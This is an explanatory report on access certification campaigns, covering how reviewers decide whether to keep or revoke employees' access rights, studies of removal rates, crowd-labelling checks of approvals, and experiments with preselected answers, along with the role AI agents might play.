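# Dividing decisions between AI agents and human reviewers in access certification

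## How access certification works and where decisions are made

Access certification is the periodic check in which an organisation reviews the permissions its people hold on its computer systems and confirms or removes each one. Each permission, or access right, allows one account to use one system, data set or function, for example to open the customer database or change a salary. Software vendors often call an access right an "entitlement" and the check an "access review". Laws and audit standards require these reviews. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that one round in a large organisation can involve hundreds of people reviewing more than a hundred thousand access rights.

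A campaign is a round of access certification with a set scope, set reviewers and a deadline. The reviewer is whoever is assigned to decide whether to keep or revoke an access right. This is traditionally a line manager or the person responsible for an application, but it can also be a program. The newest candidates are AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that gather information and take steps towards a goal. In access certification, they recommend or make decisions. Once software does part of the work, you can no longer tell who decides from the approve and revoke buttons on a reviewer's screen.

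### The life of an access right

Most access rights begin when a supervisor requests an account for a new employee. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security* (Guttman and Roback, 1995) describes the usual process. The supervisor states the level of access in the request. If the employee needs a particular application, the request goes through that application's manager so that the systems office has a formal approval. Systems staff then create the account. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means people get only the access their duties require.

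The principle of least privilege starts to weaken early. Slow processing tempts people to request more access than they need so that they won't have to wait again. When a locked-out user complains, administrators may grant too much access. Xu, Naing and colleagues studied how administrators handle such complaints in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (2017) because anecdotal evidence suggested that administrators only occasionally fixed these issues correctly.

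When an employee moves to a new role, she has to request new access rights because she can't do the work without them. Nothing comparable forces anyone to remove her old rights, which don't get in anyone's way. The NIST handbook calls the result "authorization creep". There is often a good reason to keep the old rights at first, such as a handover period in which she still helps her old team, but people rarely revoke them once the handover is over, according to TechTarget's *privilege creep*.

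The person who can remove an old access right may not know that anything has changed. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports on interviews with thirteen people who managed door or file access at universities and non-profit organisations. Some people knew what access should look like but couldn't see or change the settings, while others could change the settings but didn't know what needed changing. Six of the thirteen described relevant staff changes that nobody had told them about.

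A US inspector general identified 2,797 people who moved between offices inside FEMA, the federal disaster agency, from October 2020 through January 2022. The agency could not show that it had removed the access they no longer needed, HSToday reported. Texas did much better. In the year to August 2025, 65,309 people left or changed posts at 171 state agencies and institutions, and 1,399 of them had access to the state's financial systems or authority to approve payments. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Statewide Desk Audit* (2026) reports findings on only 27 of those 1,399. But in one of the 27 cases, either a former employee or a colleague with the same credentials approved 32 transactions worth $835,412.54 the day after the employee left.

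Some organisations connect the personnel database to the access system, so that employees who transfer automatically lose the rights that came with their old role. Schira (2018), in *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, argues that certification then finds little to correct and may cost more than it is worth. This holds only while the rules linking jobs to access rights are correct, and those rules become outdated. Kern (2026), in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (identity and access management), lists shifting responsibilities and new grants that give too much access among the causes.

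### A campaign, step by step

Someone first has to choose which access to review. SailPoint's *Certifications and Access Reviews* (2023), the manual for the commercial product IdentityIQ, gives the example of a compliance officer who schedules a quarterly review of the accounting department's access to sensitive financial systems, with each manager reviewing their own team. Events can also start a review. Oracle's *Understanding Reviewer's Actions for Effective Access Reviews* describes reviews triggered by a change of department or manager. The choice of scope decides some cases, because access outside the scope stays in place. For example, one rule that SailPoint suggests would exclude the executive management team.

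No reviewer is likely to know everything the decision requires. A line manager knows what the employee does but may not recognise what a cryptically named access right allows. The application's owner knows what the right allows but may never have met the employee. Systems staff can only compare the settings with what managers once approved, which is why NIST wanted application managers involved. Reviewers' interests also differ. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, write that people who decide on access lean towards business or towards security depending on their perspective and circumstances. The most obvious case to avoid is employees certifying their own access, which SailPoint blocks by default for everyone except system administrators. Organisations can't remove that exception, because some campaigns might then never finish.

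The reviewer then gets a list with some evidence beside each line. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, concluded that a reviewer has to understand the user, the user's job, the access rights and their history. The screen in Okta's *Review access to admin roles* covers part of that: when the user last opened the application, when it was assigned, when somebody last reviewed it and, for customers who switch this on, a machine recommendation to approve or revoke. All of this evidence depends on the accuracy of the underlying records. The Bureau of State Payrolls' *PYRL Access Review* (2025) covered 398 user IDs in Florida's payroll system, and 70 of its 75 findings concerned wrong or missing employee numbers, which tie accounts to people.

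For each line, the reviewer can approve the access right, revoke it or, if the organisation permits, allow an exception. An exception permits access against the normal rule, with a recorded reason and usually an end date. In IdentityIQ the reviewer can also delegate a line but keep the final decision, or reassign it and hand over responsibility for it. Some campaigns let a reviewer tick every line and decide them all with one click.

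An approval leaves access unchanged, but a revocation has to be carried out. In Oracle's *Perform Access Reviews*, clicking to revoke access automatically sends a removal request to the system concerned. In other systems, the software creates a task for the application's owner, who changes the setting by hand. The process also leaves a record of who decided what, and Okta's *Review campaigns* can require a written business justification for that record.

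### Six powers behind one screen

*Key Concepts*, from Radiant Logic's documentation, names three actors in a campaign: the campaign owner, the reviewer and the technical owner of the resource. Three roles are too few to show where a decision is made, so it helps to ask separately who proposes an answer, who decides, who can override the decision, who or what decides when nobody answers, who carries it out, and who checks afterwards.

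SailPoint lets an organisation add a challenge period, in which employees can object before losing access, and a second sign-off by another approver. When both are switched on, the second approver can overrule the first reviewer's decision to keep access but not a decision to revoke it.

A reviewer's failure to respond can also determine who keeps access, though this is easier to overlook. When a review is overdue, IdentityIQ can escalate it to someone with more authority or knowledge, often the reviewer's own manager. After that, a setting can automatically close every open line as revoked, allowed or excepted. Other arrangements have no such setting, so all access stays in place if the reviewer doesn't respond. One administrator whom Bauer and colleagues interviewed mailed out access lists every month; two other interviewees, who received such lists, went through them once or twice a year.

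IdentityIQ can be set to hold removals until the reviewer signs off. The sign-off then works as an approval gate, a point at which a change waits until a named person or program approves it. IdentityIQ can also be set to process each revocation as soon as the reviewer saves it, after which the reviewer can't take it back. It tracks whether removals happened only if the organisation has switched on a revocation phase. Otherwise it submits the requests and does not follow them up.

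Suppose an employee, Dana, moved from payroll to human resources three months ago and can still change salary records. Her new manager's review list has one line for this access, showing when it was granted and when it was last used (three weeks ago), with two buttons to approve or revoke it.

In the first company, the manager has to answer. She calls the payroll team, learns that Dana was covering for a sick colleague who is now back, and revokes the access. The second company has the same screen, but its campaign owner has set unanswered lines to close as "revoke" ten days after the deadline. The manager is on leave and never opens the list, so the software removes the access. The campaign owner chose that setting before the campaign began, knowing nothing about Dana. This is called automatic remediation, because no human made a separate decision on that change.

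The third company uses automatic approval. In SailPoint's version, the system approves any line that the AI service gives a thumbs up and moves it from the open list to the finished list. The manager can change the approval until she signs off. An AI agent in the service's place would read the transfer notice, see the recent use, infer that the employee still needs the access, and approve it. If the manager signs off without looking at the finished list, the agent has made the decision, but it is recorded under her name.

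| Power | First company | Second company | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Nobody | Nobody | AI agent |
| Deciding | Manager | Manager, who is away | AI agent |
| Overriding | Second approver | Second approver | Manager, until sign-off |
| Deciding when nobody answers | Manager's superior | Preset rule | Manager's superior |
| Executing | Payroll administrator | Software | Nothing to execute |
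| Checking afterwards | Internal audit | Internal audit | Internal audit |

Responsibility is unclear in the third company. Baumer and colleagues argue that once overloaded reviewers stop reflecting and adopt preset answers, whoever designed those answers shares the responsibility. They don't think the alternative is much better, since it leaves reviewers answerable for more decisions than a person can grasp.

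### Two errors, one of them quiet

A reviewer can err by keeping excessive access, which its holder does not need or should not have, or by wrongful removal, which takes away access that its holder needs. Baumer and colleagues make these errors countable by comparing the access rights people hold with those they ought to hold. Each right is held and needed (TP), held but excessive (FP), needed but missing (FN), or rightly not held (TN). The excessive share is FP / (TP + FP). Balanced accuracy averages the share of needed access rights that people hold, TP / (TP + FN), and the share of unneeded ones that they don't hold, TN / (TN + FP). By their definition, a review only removes access rights. It should lower the excessive share without lowering balanced accuracy.

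The second condition is needed because a review can reduce the share of excessive rights while making access less accurate overall. Suppose a department holds 100 access rights, of which 80 are needed and 20 are excessive, and correctly lacks another 100. The reviewer removes ten rights, four of them excessive and six needed. The excessive share falls from 20 per cent to 17.8 per cent (16 out of 90), but balanced accuracy also falls, from 91.7 per cent to 89.6 per cent, because the department has lost six rights it needed for legitimate work.

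In real organisations, wrongly revoking access and wrongly keeping it have very different consequences for the reviewer. If Dana loses access to the payroll system while she still needs it, she finds out the next time she tries to use it, and the one person who revoked her access is held responsible. If she keeps access she shouldn't have, nothing happens that day, or perhaps ever, and everyone who approved it in earlier campaigns shares the blame, as Baumer and colleagues point out. A challenge period further favours keeping access, because it lets people who are losing access object, and nobody has a similar motive to object to access that stays.

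"Noticed at once" means only that the person locked out notices. According to *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people in a multinational company, those who decide on security often don't see access problems or their consequences. Staff may work around a block and never report it.

### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

With incentives like these, a reviewer who mainly wants to stay out of trouble approves everything. Rubber-stamping, or approving items without examining them, happens even without AI. One expert told Baumer and colleagues about a campaign that required a note on every access right, in which one user typed question marks into every field.

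Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without checking adequately. It can affect even diligent reviewers. Another expert in the same study described people who want to decide carefully but have too many lines to review, and who could focus on the highlighted ones. This is sensible if the highlighting is good, but if the software fails to highlight Dana's payroll access, checking the other lines carefully won't catch it.

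Rubber-stamping and automation bias leave identical records when a machine recommends approval on every line. If the recommendation on Dana's line were "revoke", a rubber-stamper would still approve, but a reviewer with automation bias would revoke. Better recommendations would therefore help only the reviewer with automation bias. An organisation that looks only at its totals can't be sure it has a problem because, as Schira warns, a very low share of removals could mean extremely good controls or tired reviewers.

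## What reviewers did with 71,464 access rights

Few research papers deal with access reviews, as Baumer and colleagues note, and fewer still contain the decisions of real reviewers. In *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) analysed the record of a whole campaign at a European company with more than 15,000 employees, which Kern later described as a large telecommunications provider. The company runs these campaigns every quarter because regulations require it to. The study grew out of questions from customers of a firm that sells review software, such as how to tell whether their reviewers were working carefully enough.

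The campaign covered 71,464 access rights, which 10,891 employees held in 13 applications. The company divided them among 855 reviewers.

| Outcome | Access rights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Removed | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

On average, a reviewer had 84 access rights to decide on and removed one. The removal rate of 1.2 per cent is a share of all the access rights under review, which is the usual way of counting. Schira, for example, counts two removals out of 25 access rights as 8 per cent. As a share of only the access rights that somebody decided on, the rate is 1.3 per cent.

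Reviewers left almost four times as many lines undecided as they removed, for reasons such as illness and technical trouble. Groll and colleagues excluded these lines from their analysis. A campaign that closes unanswered lines as "revoke" would have removed far more access because of missing answers than because of reviewers' decisions.

### How much access was excessive?

Baumer and colleagues later asked ten specialists in Germany to estimate what share of access is excessive in mid-sized and large organisations. The specialists had five to nineteen years' experience managing, building or advising clients on access systems. Their average estimate was 22.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Baumer and colleagues compared this with the 1.2 per cent that the telecommunications company's reviewers removed and saw a clear need for improvement.

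The two figures can't be combined into a miss rate, because the experts weren't judging this company. If 22.8 per cent of its access rights, or about 16,300, were excessive, the reviewers missed about 95 per cent of those even if all 887 removals were correct. If only 2 per cent were excessive, the same removals would mean that the reviewers missed 38 per cent, and if the true share was 1.2 per cent, they may have missed nothing.

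The experts' figure may be too high for this company. Six of the ten experts were consultants, who presumably see more of the organisations that need help. The company also reviews everything each quarter, which gives excessive access less time to build up. But frequent reviews only help if reviewers remove access, and at 1.2 per cent a quarter, they would remove less than 5 per cent of access rights in a year.

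The gap is wide enough that the reviewers probably missed some access that should have been removed. The amount is unknown, because measuring it would require a list of the access each employee should have. Kern notes that organisations don't usually have such a list in a structured form.

### Asking the other reviewers

Without that list, Groll and colleagues looked for approvals that other reviewers would probably not have given. They borrowed the idea from crowd labelling, in which many people sort data into categories, such as galaxy photographs by shape. Crowd labelling projects typically show the same item to several people so they can use the majority's answer. An access review can't do this because each line usually has only one reviewer.

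Tomer Geva and Maytal Saar-Tsechansky had already found a way around this problem. They trained a separate model on each person's past decisions and counted the models' predictions as votes in place of the people's own. They used the votes to rank decision-makers, whereas Groll and colleagues wanted to find individual bad decisions.

Each line in an access review links an employee to an access right, and both have attributes, such as the employee's job or the application concerned. The software builds a model of each reviewer by learning which combinations of attributes she approved and which she removed. The model can then predict what she would have decided about a line she never saw. To examine an approval, the software collects predictions for that line from the models of all reviewers except the one who approved it.

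Someone has to choose which attributes the models use, a task Groll and colleagues call critical and complex. An employee's job may have a lot to do with the access she needs, while her gender usually has nothing to do with it.

In this arrangement, software's only role in a campaign is to check the reviewer's decisions afterwards. She decides before the models vote, so she can't simply follow their recommendations.

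### Why the first version approved almost everything

The first version was useless because the models voted to approve nearly every line. This was partly because reviewers had approved almost everything, so the models learned to do the same. Many models also had to vote on access unlike any their reviewers had decided on. For example, a model based on a reviewer's decisions about marketing staff and one application might have to vote on a software developer's access to a different application. Without relevant decisions to draw on, it defaulted to "approve". Other models were based on very few decisions, sometimes only one. These uninformed votes outweighed correct votes to remove access.

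Groll and colleagues responded by giving more weight to models whose reviewers had relevant experience. For each model, the software counts how many attributes in the reviewer's past decisions match those of the line in question. It then uses an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to convert the count into a weight between 0 and 1. Models with few matches get almost no weight. Once a model has plenty of matches, further ones make little difference, so a handful of very busy reviewers can't dominate the vote.

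The quality score of an approval is the weighted share of votes in its favour:

q(d, r) = (sum of e(d, b) over models that vote to approve) / (sum of e(d, b) over all models)

Here d is the decision, r is the reviewer who made it, b is a model and e(d, b) is that model's experience weight. Both sums leave out r's own model. If q falls below a chosen threshold, the software flags the approval as doubtful.

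Take Dana, who moved from payroll to human resources and can still change salary records. Suppose her new manager approves this access, and the models of eight other reviewers vote on it. The numbers here are invented. The weight is 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − 20) / 5)), where m is the number of matches, so a model with 20 matches gets a weight of 0.5. (Without the shift by 20, a model with no matches at all would get 0.5, which would defeat the purpose.)

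| Whose model | Matches | Weight | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another human resources manager | 40 | 0.98 | Remove |
| The payroll manager | 30 | 0.88 | Remove |
| A finance manager | 25 | 0.73 | Approve |
| Five managers in unrelated departments | 0 each | 0.02 each | Approve |

Six of the eight models vote to approve. With equal votes the score would be 0.75, above the threshold of 0.6, so the approval would pass. With weights, the approving votes add up to 0.73 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.83 out of a total of 2.69, so q is 0.31 and the software flags the line.

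Someone has to set the threshold by hand. Groll and colleagues found that about 0.6 worked well on their data, but they argue that the best value varies by company because it depends on how heavily past decisions lean towards approval.

### Thirty-three doubtful approvals

Groll and colleagues tested the weighted version on the 36,181 review lines for one large application: 34,744 approvals, 383 removals and 1,054 lines without a decision. Using three attributes and a threshold of 0.6, the software flagged 33 approvals. The researchers investigated all 33 with specialists from the company and the software firm, and confirmed that 30 were wrong.

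That is a success rate of 91 per cent, but the software flagged only about one approval in a thousand. The researchers had chosen a strict setting so that the specialists could examine each case properly. They expected a higher threshold to produce more findings but a lower share of correct ones. The specialists presumably also knew that the software had flagged every case they saw, which may have made them more likely to agree.

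Nobody checked a sample of the other 34,711 approvals, so the number of errors among them is unknown. If 1 per cent of all the approvals were wrong, there were 347 errors and the software found fewer than one in eleven. If the specialists had checked a random sample of 300 unflagged approvals and found no errors, they could have been fairly confident that the error rate was below about 1 per cent. Planting lines with known answers in the campaign would have measured how often the reviewers themselves missed errors.

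Four of the doubtful approvals were for two employees who had left the company during the previous month. Their manager knew they had left and marked the rest of their access for removal. But a system administrator was responsible for these four access rights and approved them without having been told that the employees had left.

More care might not have helped, because the administrator lacked a fact that the manager had. The company's campaign specialists found cases like this especially valuable because they exposed problems in how the company shares knowledge. In other cases, reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly. These errors need different remedies. A confirmation step might catch a wrong button press, but it would not give the administrator the missing fact.

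An AI agent with up-to-date personnel records could have flagged the departed employees' access, but one trained only on the administrator's past approvals would probably have approved it too.

### What software learns from past approvals

The company's reviewers approved 98.7 per cent of the lines they decided. A program that approved every line would have matched their decisions equally often without learning anything about access, and it would have removed nothing. An organisation that judges an AI agent by how often it matches past decisions could easily mistake such a program for an excellent one. The organisation would learn more by checking how many of the 887 removals the agent would also have made.

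The shortage of removals is the easier problem, since developers can give rare examples more weight in training. Wrong approvals are much harder to deal with, because nothing in the data marks them as wrong. The weighted vote doesn't solve this, because it assumes that reviewers who have decided many similar lines have decided them well. Suppose every human resources manager has spent years approving the same outdated payroll access. Their models get the most weight and all vote to approve, so the software flags nothing. Because the method looks for approvals that are out of line with colleagues' decisions, it can't find a mistake that everyone makes.

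An AI agent trained on such approvals would recommend more of them. If reviewers followed its advice and the organisation trained the next version on their answers, the new training data would repeat the old mistakes as if reviewers had independently confirmed them.

Kern considers removals a safer guide than approvals. Reviewers tend to approve when in doubt, so a removal very likely means that the access was excessive. But there are only 887 removals, and some may be wrong. Groll and colleagues set out to assess only approvals, so the number of wrongful removals is also unknown.

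Kern and several colleagues have also tried learning from the history of changes to people's access. A new employee's access rights are more likely to be correct than a long-serving employee's, because unneeded rights haven't had time to accumulate. The logs also show which access people gain and lose when they change departments. At a large pharmaceutical technology company, the researchers extracted patterns from these logs and found 1,157 cases in which an employee's role (a bundle of access rights) contradicted one of 20 strong patterns. The company's specialists looked at a selection and confirmed that it included likely cases of excessive access, but checking every case would have taken too much of their time. One limitation of this approach is that if a company rarely removes old access after a transfer, its logs contain few removals to learn from.

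Language models could draw on other evidence, such as written descriptions of jobs and access rights. Kern, whose dissertation appeared in 2026, knew of no research that had tried language models on these problems. An AI agent that works from such documents needn't repeat past approvals, but it may well do so if its developers train it on those approvals or give it earlier decisions as examples.

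### Removal rates at two other companies

One campaign can't show whether 1.2 per cent is unusual. Schira recommends that a company compare its removal rate with its own earlier rates, because the normal rate depends on how well it grants and withdraws access between campaigns. Comparisons between companies are harder, and published rates with a stated method are scarce. In *Leveraging Dynamic Information for Identity and Access Management*, Puchta, Groll and Pernul report four such rates from reviews in 2019 and 2020 at two companies with the pseudonyms FinCorp, which works in finance and insurance, and EngineCorp, which makes machine parts.

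| Company | Extra information for reviewers | Access assignments reviewed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCorp | Whether the access was still needed | 23,260 | 21.62% |
| FinCorp | None | 9,006 | 4.67% |
| EngineCorp | Whether anyone had used the access recently | 3,635 | 7.21% |
| EngineCorp | None | 17,212 | 2.72% |

At both companies, reviewers removed far more access when they had an extra piece of information. Puchta and colleagues confirmed with a chi-squared test for each company that the differences are much too large to be chance, but the tests don't show what caused them. The two reviews at each company covered different kinds of access, although mostly the same people carried them out.

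FinCorp had nearly finished bundling access rights into standard roles. The review with the 21.62 per cent removal rate covered access that had not gone into any role, and such access is probably more likely to be excessive. The other review covered the roles, along with special accounts for trainees. So although 21.62 per cent is close to the experts' 22.8 per cent, it doesn't confirm their estimate for access in general.

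The extra information at FinCorp was also unusually strong. During the project, staff had met with individual departments and recorded whether each department still needed particular access, and reviewers saw the result as a yes or a no. Some of the 21.62 per cent may therefore reflect managers carrying out decisions that their departments had in effect already made.

EngineCorp's reviewers got a weaker hint. They were checking what each bundle of access rights contained, and the screen showed whether anyone with the bundle had used a given part of it in the past six months. The company's other review covered individual accounts, and removing part of a bundle is a different decision from removing one person's access. Six months is also short for some work, since an employee may need a function only once a year.

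Puchta and colleagues treat a higher removal rate as a sign of better decisions. That is reasonable if reviewers normally remove too little access, but the researchers did not report checking whether the removed access was excessive. A review that removed access at random could also have a high removal rate.

In the three reviews without extra information, including the one at the telecommunications company, reviewers removed 1.2, 2.7 and 4.7 per cent of access rights. Puchta and colleagues say that even 4.7 per cent is quite high compared with other projects they have worked on. However, Nexis, a German firm that sells access review software, employed at least one author of each of the three studies that supply these rates and the expert estimate.

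Puchta and colleagues acknowledge that their reviews were not set up identically. They explain that it would make no economic sense for a company to have different employees repeat the same review just to test one change to the screen. Researchers can run that kind of test with volunteers and an invented company, as Baumer and colleagues did when they tested preselected answers.

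## How preselected answers change what reviewers remove

Before testing a new review screen on volunteers, Jaferian and colleagues interviewed 19 security practitioners to find out what makes access reviews hard (Jaferian, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, 2014). The interviews pointed to five difficulties, which Baumer and colleagues later confirmed with their own experts.

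Access reviews are difficult partly because the number of accounts and access rights soon outgrows what a person can examine. Reviewers who don't understand an access right have to guess, and they usually guess "keep". Reviews also keep coming round, and managers don't see them as their job. Some organisations make this worse by running a review every quarter when the rules only require one a year, hoping to avoid failing through lack of participation. People who make so many decisions by hand will inevitably make mistakes. In exceptional cases, such as when an employee is covering for a colleague on leave, access looks wrong to anyone who doesn't know about the arrangement.

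Jaferian and colleagues then designed a screen called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial products on seven review tasks. The paper reports 340 participants, while the thesis reports 430. People worked more efficiently with AuthzMap on five of the seven tasks, but accuracy improved on only one and got worse on another.

Unlike a better display, a preselected answer proposes a decision. When the reviewer opens the list, each line already has "approve" or "remove" selected, and the reviewer can change it. Behavioural researchers call this a nudge, a design feature that steers people towards one option while leaving the others open.

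Baumer and colleagues asked their ten experts to rate how thirteen kinds of nudge would affect each of the five difficulties, from −2 (very harmful) to +2 (very helpful). Presets scored +2 for scale and for frequency because they save work, and −2 for lack of knowledge and for human error because people might confirm them without thinking. No other nudge scored −2 on any difficulty. Four experts questioned whether presets would comply with the rules, and three asked whether confirming a preset is really a decision.

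### A marketing department with 160 access rights

Baumer and colleagues recruited 102 students in Germany, most of them in business informatics or IT security. Each student played the busy head of marketing at a fictional company and reviewed 160 access rights. The students didn't know that the study was about nudges. They used a commercial review tool from Nexis, which employs two of the four researchers.

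A one-page document described what the department's three teams do. It mentioned, for example, that graphic designers need Photoshop and that a trainee had moved from the graphic design team to the social media team. From this, a careful reader could work out which 80 access rights were needed and which 80 were excessive. Because the company was invented, the reviewers' decisions could be checked against known answers. Kern knew of no research outside the dissertation on how to determine whether reviewers in real companies had decided correctly.

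The researchers randomly assigned 34 students to each of three versions of the screen. One had no preselected answers, one preselected "approve" on every line, and one preselected "remove" on every line. Afterwards the students rated the strain on a scale from −3 to +3, using questions from a workload questionnaire developed at NASA.

| Average per student | No preset | Preset "approve" | Preset "remove" |
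|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 26 | 19 | 21 |
| Access rights removed, of 160 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| Excessive ones removed, of 80 | 60 | 59 | 64 |
| Needed ones removed, of 80 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Balanced accuracy | 91.9% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Excessive share of the rights kept | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Mental demand | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Frustration | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The paper doesn't list how many excessive and how many needed rights reviewers removed, but readers can calculate both numbers from its averages for removals and balanced accuracy. These numbers make the results much easier to understand.

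### What the percentages count

At the start, the employees had all 80 (100 per cent) of the access rights they needed and lacked 232 (74.4 per cent) of the 312 they shouldn't have had. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two percentages, so it started at 87.2 per cent, and a student who approved every line would have left it there. The 102 students averaged 91.2 per cent, which is closer to that starting score than to a perfect 100 per cent.

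If a student removes *e* excessive rights and *n* needed ones, the formula becomes:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(80 − n) / 80 + (232 + e) / 312]

Reviewers in the group without presets removed about 60 excessive rights and about 8 needed ones. These estimates follow from the total removed (*e* + *n* = 67.5) and the balanced accuracy of 0.919.

Under the formula, each excessive right removed raises the measure by 0.16 percentage points, and each needed right removed lowers it by 0.63, about four times as much. This ratio comes from the 232 access rights that nobody held, not from how harmful either error is, and a different invented company would have produced a different ratio. Baumer and colleagues consider wrongly approving excessive access the worse error, because it gives a false sense of security, but their measure penalises wrongful removals more heavily.

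At the start, 80 of the 160 rights held, or 50 per cent, were excessive. A typical student without presets kept about 92 rights, of which about 20, or a little over a fifth, were excessive.

Baumer and colleagues inferred that the "remove" group removed fewer excessive rights than the group without presets, because a higher share of the rights it kept were excessive (22.9 per cent). The counts show that it removed more, 64 against 60. The share and the counts can disagree because the published share is an average of each student's own share, so a few very poor reviews can raise it. One student in the "remove" group removed everything, which makes that student's share zero divided by zero. Treating that as 100 per cent would alone raise the group's average by more than the 1.9 points that separate it from the group without presets.

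Counting both kinds of error, students made an average of 28 wrong decisions without presets, 28 with "approve" preselected and 29 with "remove" preselected. The "remove" preset led them to catch four or five more excessive rights but also to take away about five more that employees needed, so the total number of mistakes hardly changed.

### Which differences could be chance

The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether the groups' ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The groups differed significantly in the number of removals (p = 0.039), mental demand (p = 0.049) and frustration (p = 0.038). In pairwise comparisons, the students with "remove" preselected reported less mental demand and frustration than those without presets.

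All three results only just pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and with nine measures in the results table, one or two could have passed by chance. Mental demand and frustration also rose and fell together, so they are hardly independent findings. The effect on removals is plausible, since presets have changed people's choices in many other settings, but it needs replication.

The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took, although the paper's conclusion reports time savings of up to 24.3 per cent. The groups' average times were five to seven minutes apart, while times within each group typically varied by ten to fifteen minutes.

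None of the measures of decision quality differed significantly between the groups. Baumer and colleagues weren't surprised, because a preset that was the same on every line was right for exactly half the lines and wrong for the other half, so its good and bad effects could cancel out. The study was also small. The researchers calculated that it had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 13 per cent chance of detecting a small one, so uniform presets may still make decisions somewhat better or worse.

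### Why students kept too much without being nudged

Even without presets, the students approved 57.8 per cent of the access rights, when only half should have been approved. They had few of the usual reasons to approve too many, since no real colleague would complain about losing access and nobody would blame them for a wrong removal.

Baumer and colleagues suggest status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are, which William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser described in 1988. The students were reviewing access that employees already had, so approving it changed nothing. This would also explain why preselecting "approve" had so little effect, with an approval rate of 58.7 per cent, since the students were already biased towards approving. Preselecting "remove" created a new status quo that favoured removal, and the approval rate fell to 51.8 per cent.

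The researchers acknowledge that the study wasn't designed to test this explanation, and at least one other is possible. The one-page document warned that an employee without the necessary access might be unable to work until a slow help-desk request restored it. It also warned about the security risk of excessive access, but a student who was unsure about a line could reasonably have decided that wrongly keeping access was safer than wrongly removing it.

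These students got 29 of 160 decisions wrong. Their approval rate was still 51.8 per cent, close to the correct 50 per cent, because their wrong approvals and wrong rejections nearly balanced.

### People who didn't review at all

Of the 102 students, 99 left access in a better state than they found it, by the researchers' definition. Of the three who didn't, one in the "approve" group had approved every line, and one in the "remove" group had removed every line.

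Two people are too few to prove anything, but both did what the preset made easiest. With presets, the campaign owner has already chosen the answer that a rubber-stamping reviewer would otherwise have to choose. In a real company, only the student who removed everything would be caught quickly, because the whole department would be locked out the next morning.

The evidence is mixed on whether an organisation could catch such reviewers by timing them. Baumer and colleagues found no significant correlation between time and decision quality across all the students. But the six students who finished in six minutes or less, just over two seconds per line, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1 per cent, ten points lower than they would have scored by approving everything.

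These findings are compatible. A correlation measures a steady trend across all 102 students, so six bad results at one end barely affect it. Very fast reviews were often poor, but among students who took longer, extra time didn't reliably lead to better decisions. Results also varied a lot among the six, and a single student who removed everything would score 50 per cent and lower the average of such a small group. The researchers sensibly suggest contacting the reviewer or asking a second person to check the decisions, rather than throwing out fast reviews.

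They also suggest asking reviewers to rate their own work, because the students' self-ratings matched their actual accuracy fairly closely (a correlation of 0.61). This is less promising in a company, because a manager who admits to a careless review may have to redo it, while the students had no reason to hide one.

### Correct presets against wrong ones

A preset of "approve" is correct for the 80 needed access rights, and a preset of "remove" is correct for the 80 excessive ones. Baumer and colleagues regrouped the reviewers' decisions by whether the preset was correct. The set with correct presets combined the "approve" group's decisions on needed rights with the "remove" group's decisions on excessive ones. The set with wrong presets contained the remaining decisions from both groups.

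Of the access rights that students kept, 17.8 per cent were excessive when the presets were correct and 23.8 per cent when they were wrong. In 160 decisions, students made about 23 mistakes with correct presets, 28 without presets, and about 34 with wrong presets.

The two students who approved or removed everything account for a good part of this gap. They followed every preset, so together they made 160 mistakes in the set with wrong presets and none in the other. Without them, the gap shrinks from about eleven mistakes per review to between six and seven.

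The other students mostly decided for themselves. When every preset was wrong, students overruled almost four out of five. Baumer and colleagues conclude that reviewers make the final decision and that some of their experts had been too pessimistic. They also found no significant connection between the presets' influence and the difficulty of a line, which they measured by the error rate in the group without presets.

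Students also overruled correct presets, about 23 times in 160. Suppose an AI agent gave the right recommendation on 144 of 160 lines and the wrong one on 16. If students treated its recommendations as they treated the presets, they would correct about 13 of the 16 mistakes and add about 21 of their own. That would leave about 24 mistakes, fewer than the students made without help but more than the agent made alone.

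### Why a uniform preset is not an AI recommendation

Real reviewers probably wouldn't treat an AI agent's recommendations the way students treat a uniform preset. After a few screens, a student can see that "approve" is preselected on every line and that they have to read the document to find the answer. An AI agent's recommendations differ from line to line and may come with reasons. If the first thirty look right, the reviewer has grounds to trust the thirty-first and may stop checking.

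The gap between 17.8 and 23.8 per cent may therefore understate how much recommendations matter. Reviewers would have a reason to follow recommendations, so good ones could help more than correct presets did, and bad ones could do more damage than incorrect presets did, especially when they are rare and look like the others. The regrouping can't show this, because no student saw a mixture of presets.

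Baumer and colleagues suggest a design between the two, with different presets for different groups of access rights. A company might preselect "approve" for harmless utility programs and "remove" for access to servers. These presets would at least reflect how risky each type of access is, but not whether a particular employee needs it.

### From students to managers

The students' error rates can't be applied directly to managers. The students had a page that told them what each team needed, while many managers have to find that out themselves. The students also had little at stake beyond a raffle for a €100 gift card. But most had a background in IT security or business informatics, which may have made them more willing to remove access than a real head of marketing, who has to work with the affected employees.

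The study's even split between needed and excessive rights matters most for the "remove" preset. With that split, the preset added about as many wrongful removals as correct ones, compared with no preset. Suppose instead that a company has 1,000 access rights and about 23 per cent are excessive, as the experts estimated. If its reviewers had the students' error rates, preselecting "remove" would lead them to catch about 13 more excessive rights than with no preset, but also to wrongly remove about 50 more needed ones, because most of the rights they reviewed would be needed.

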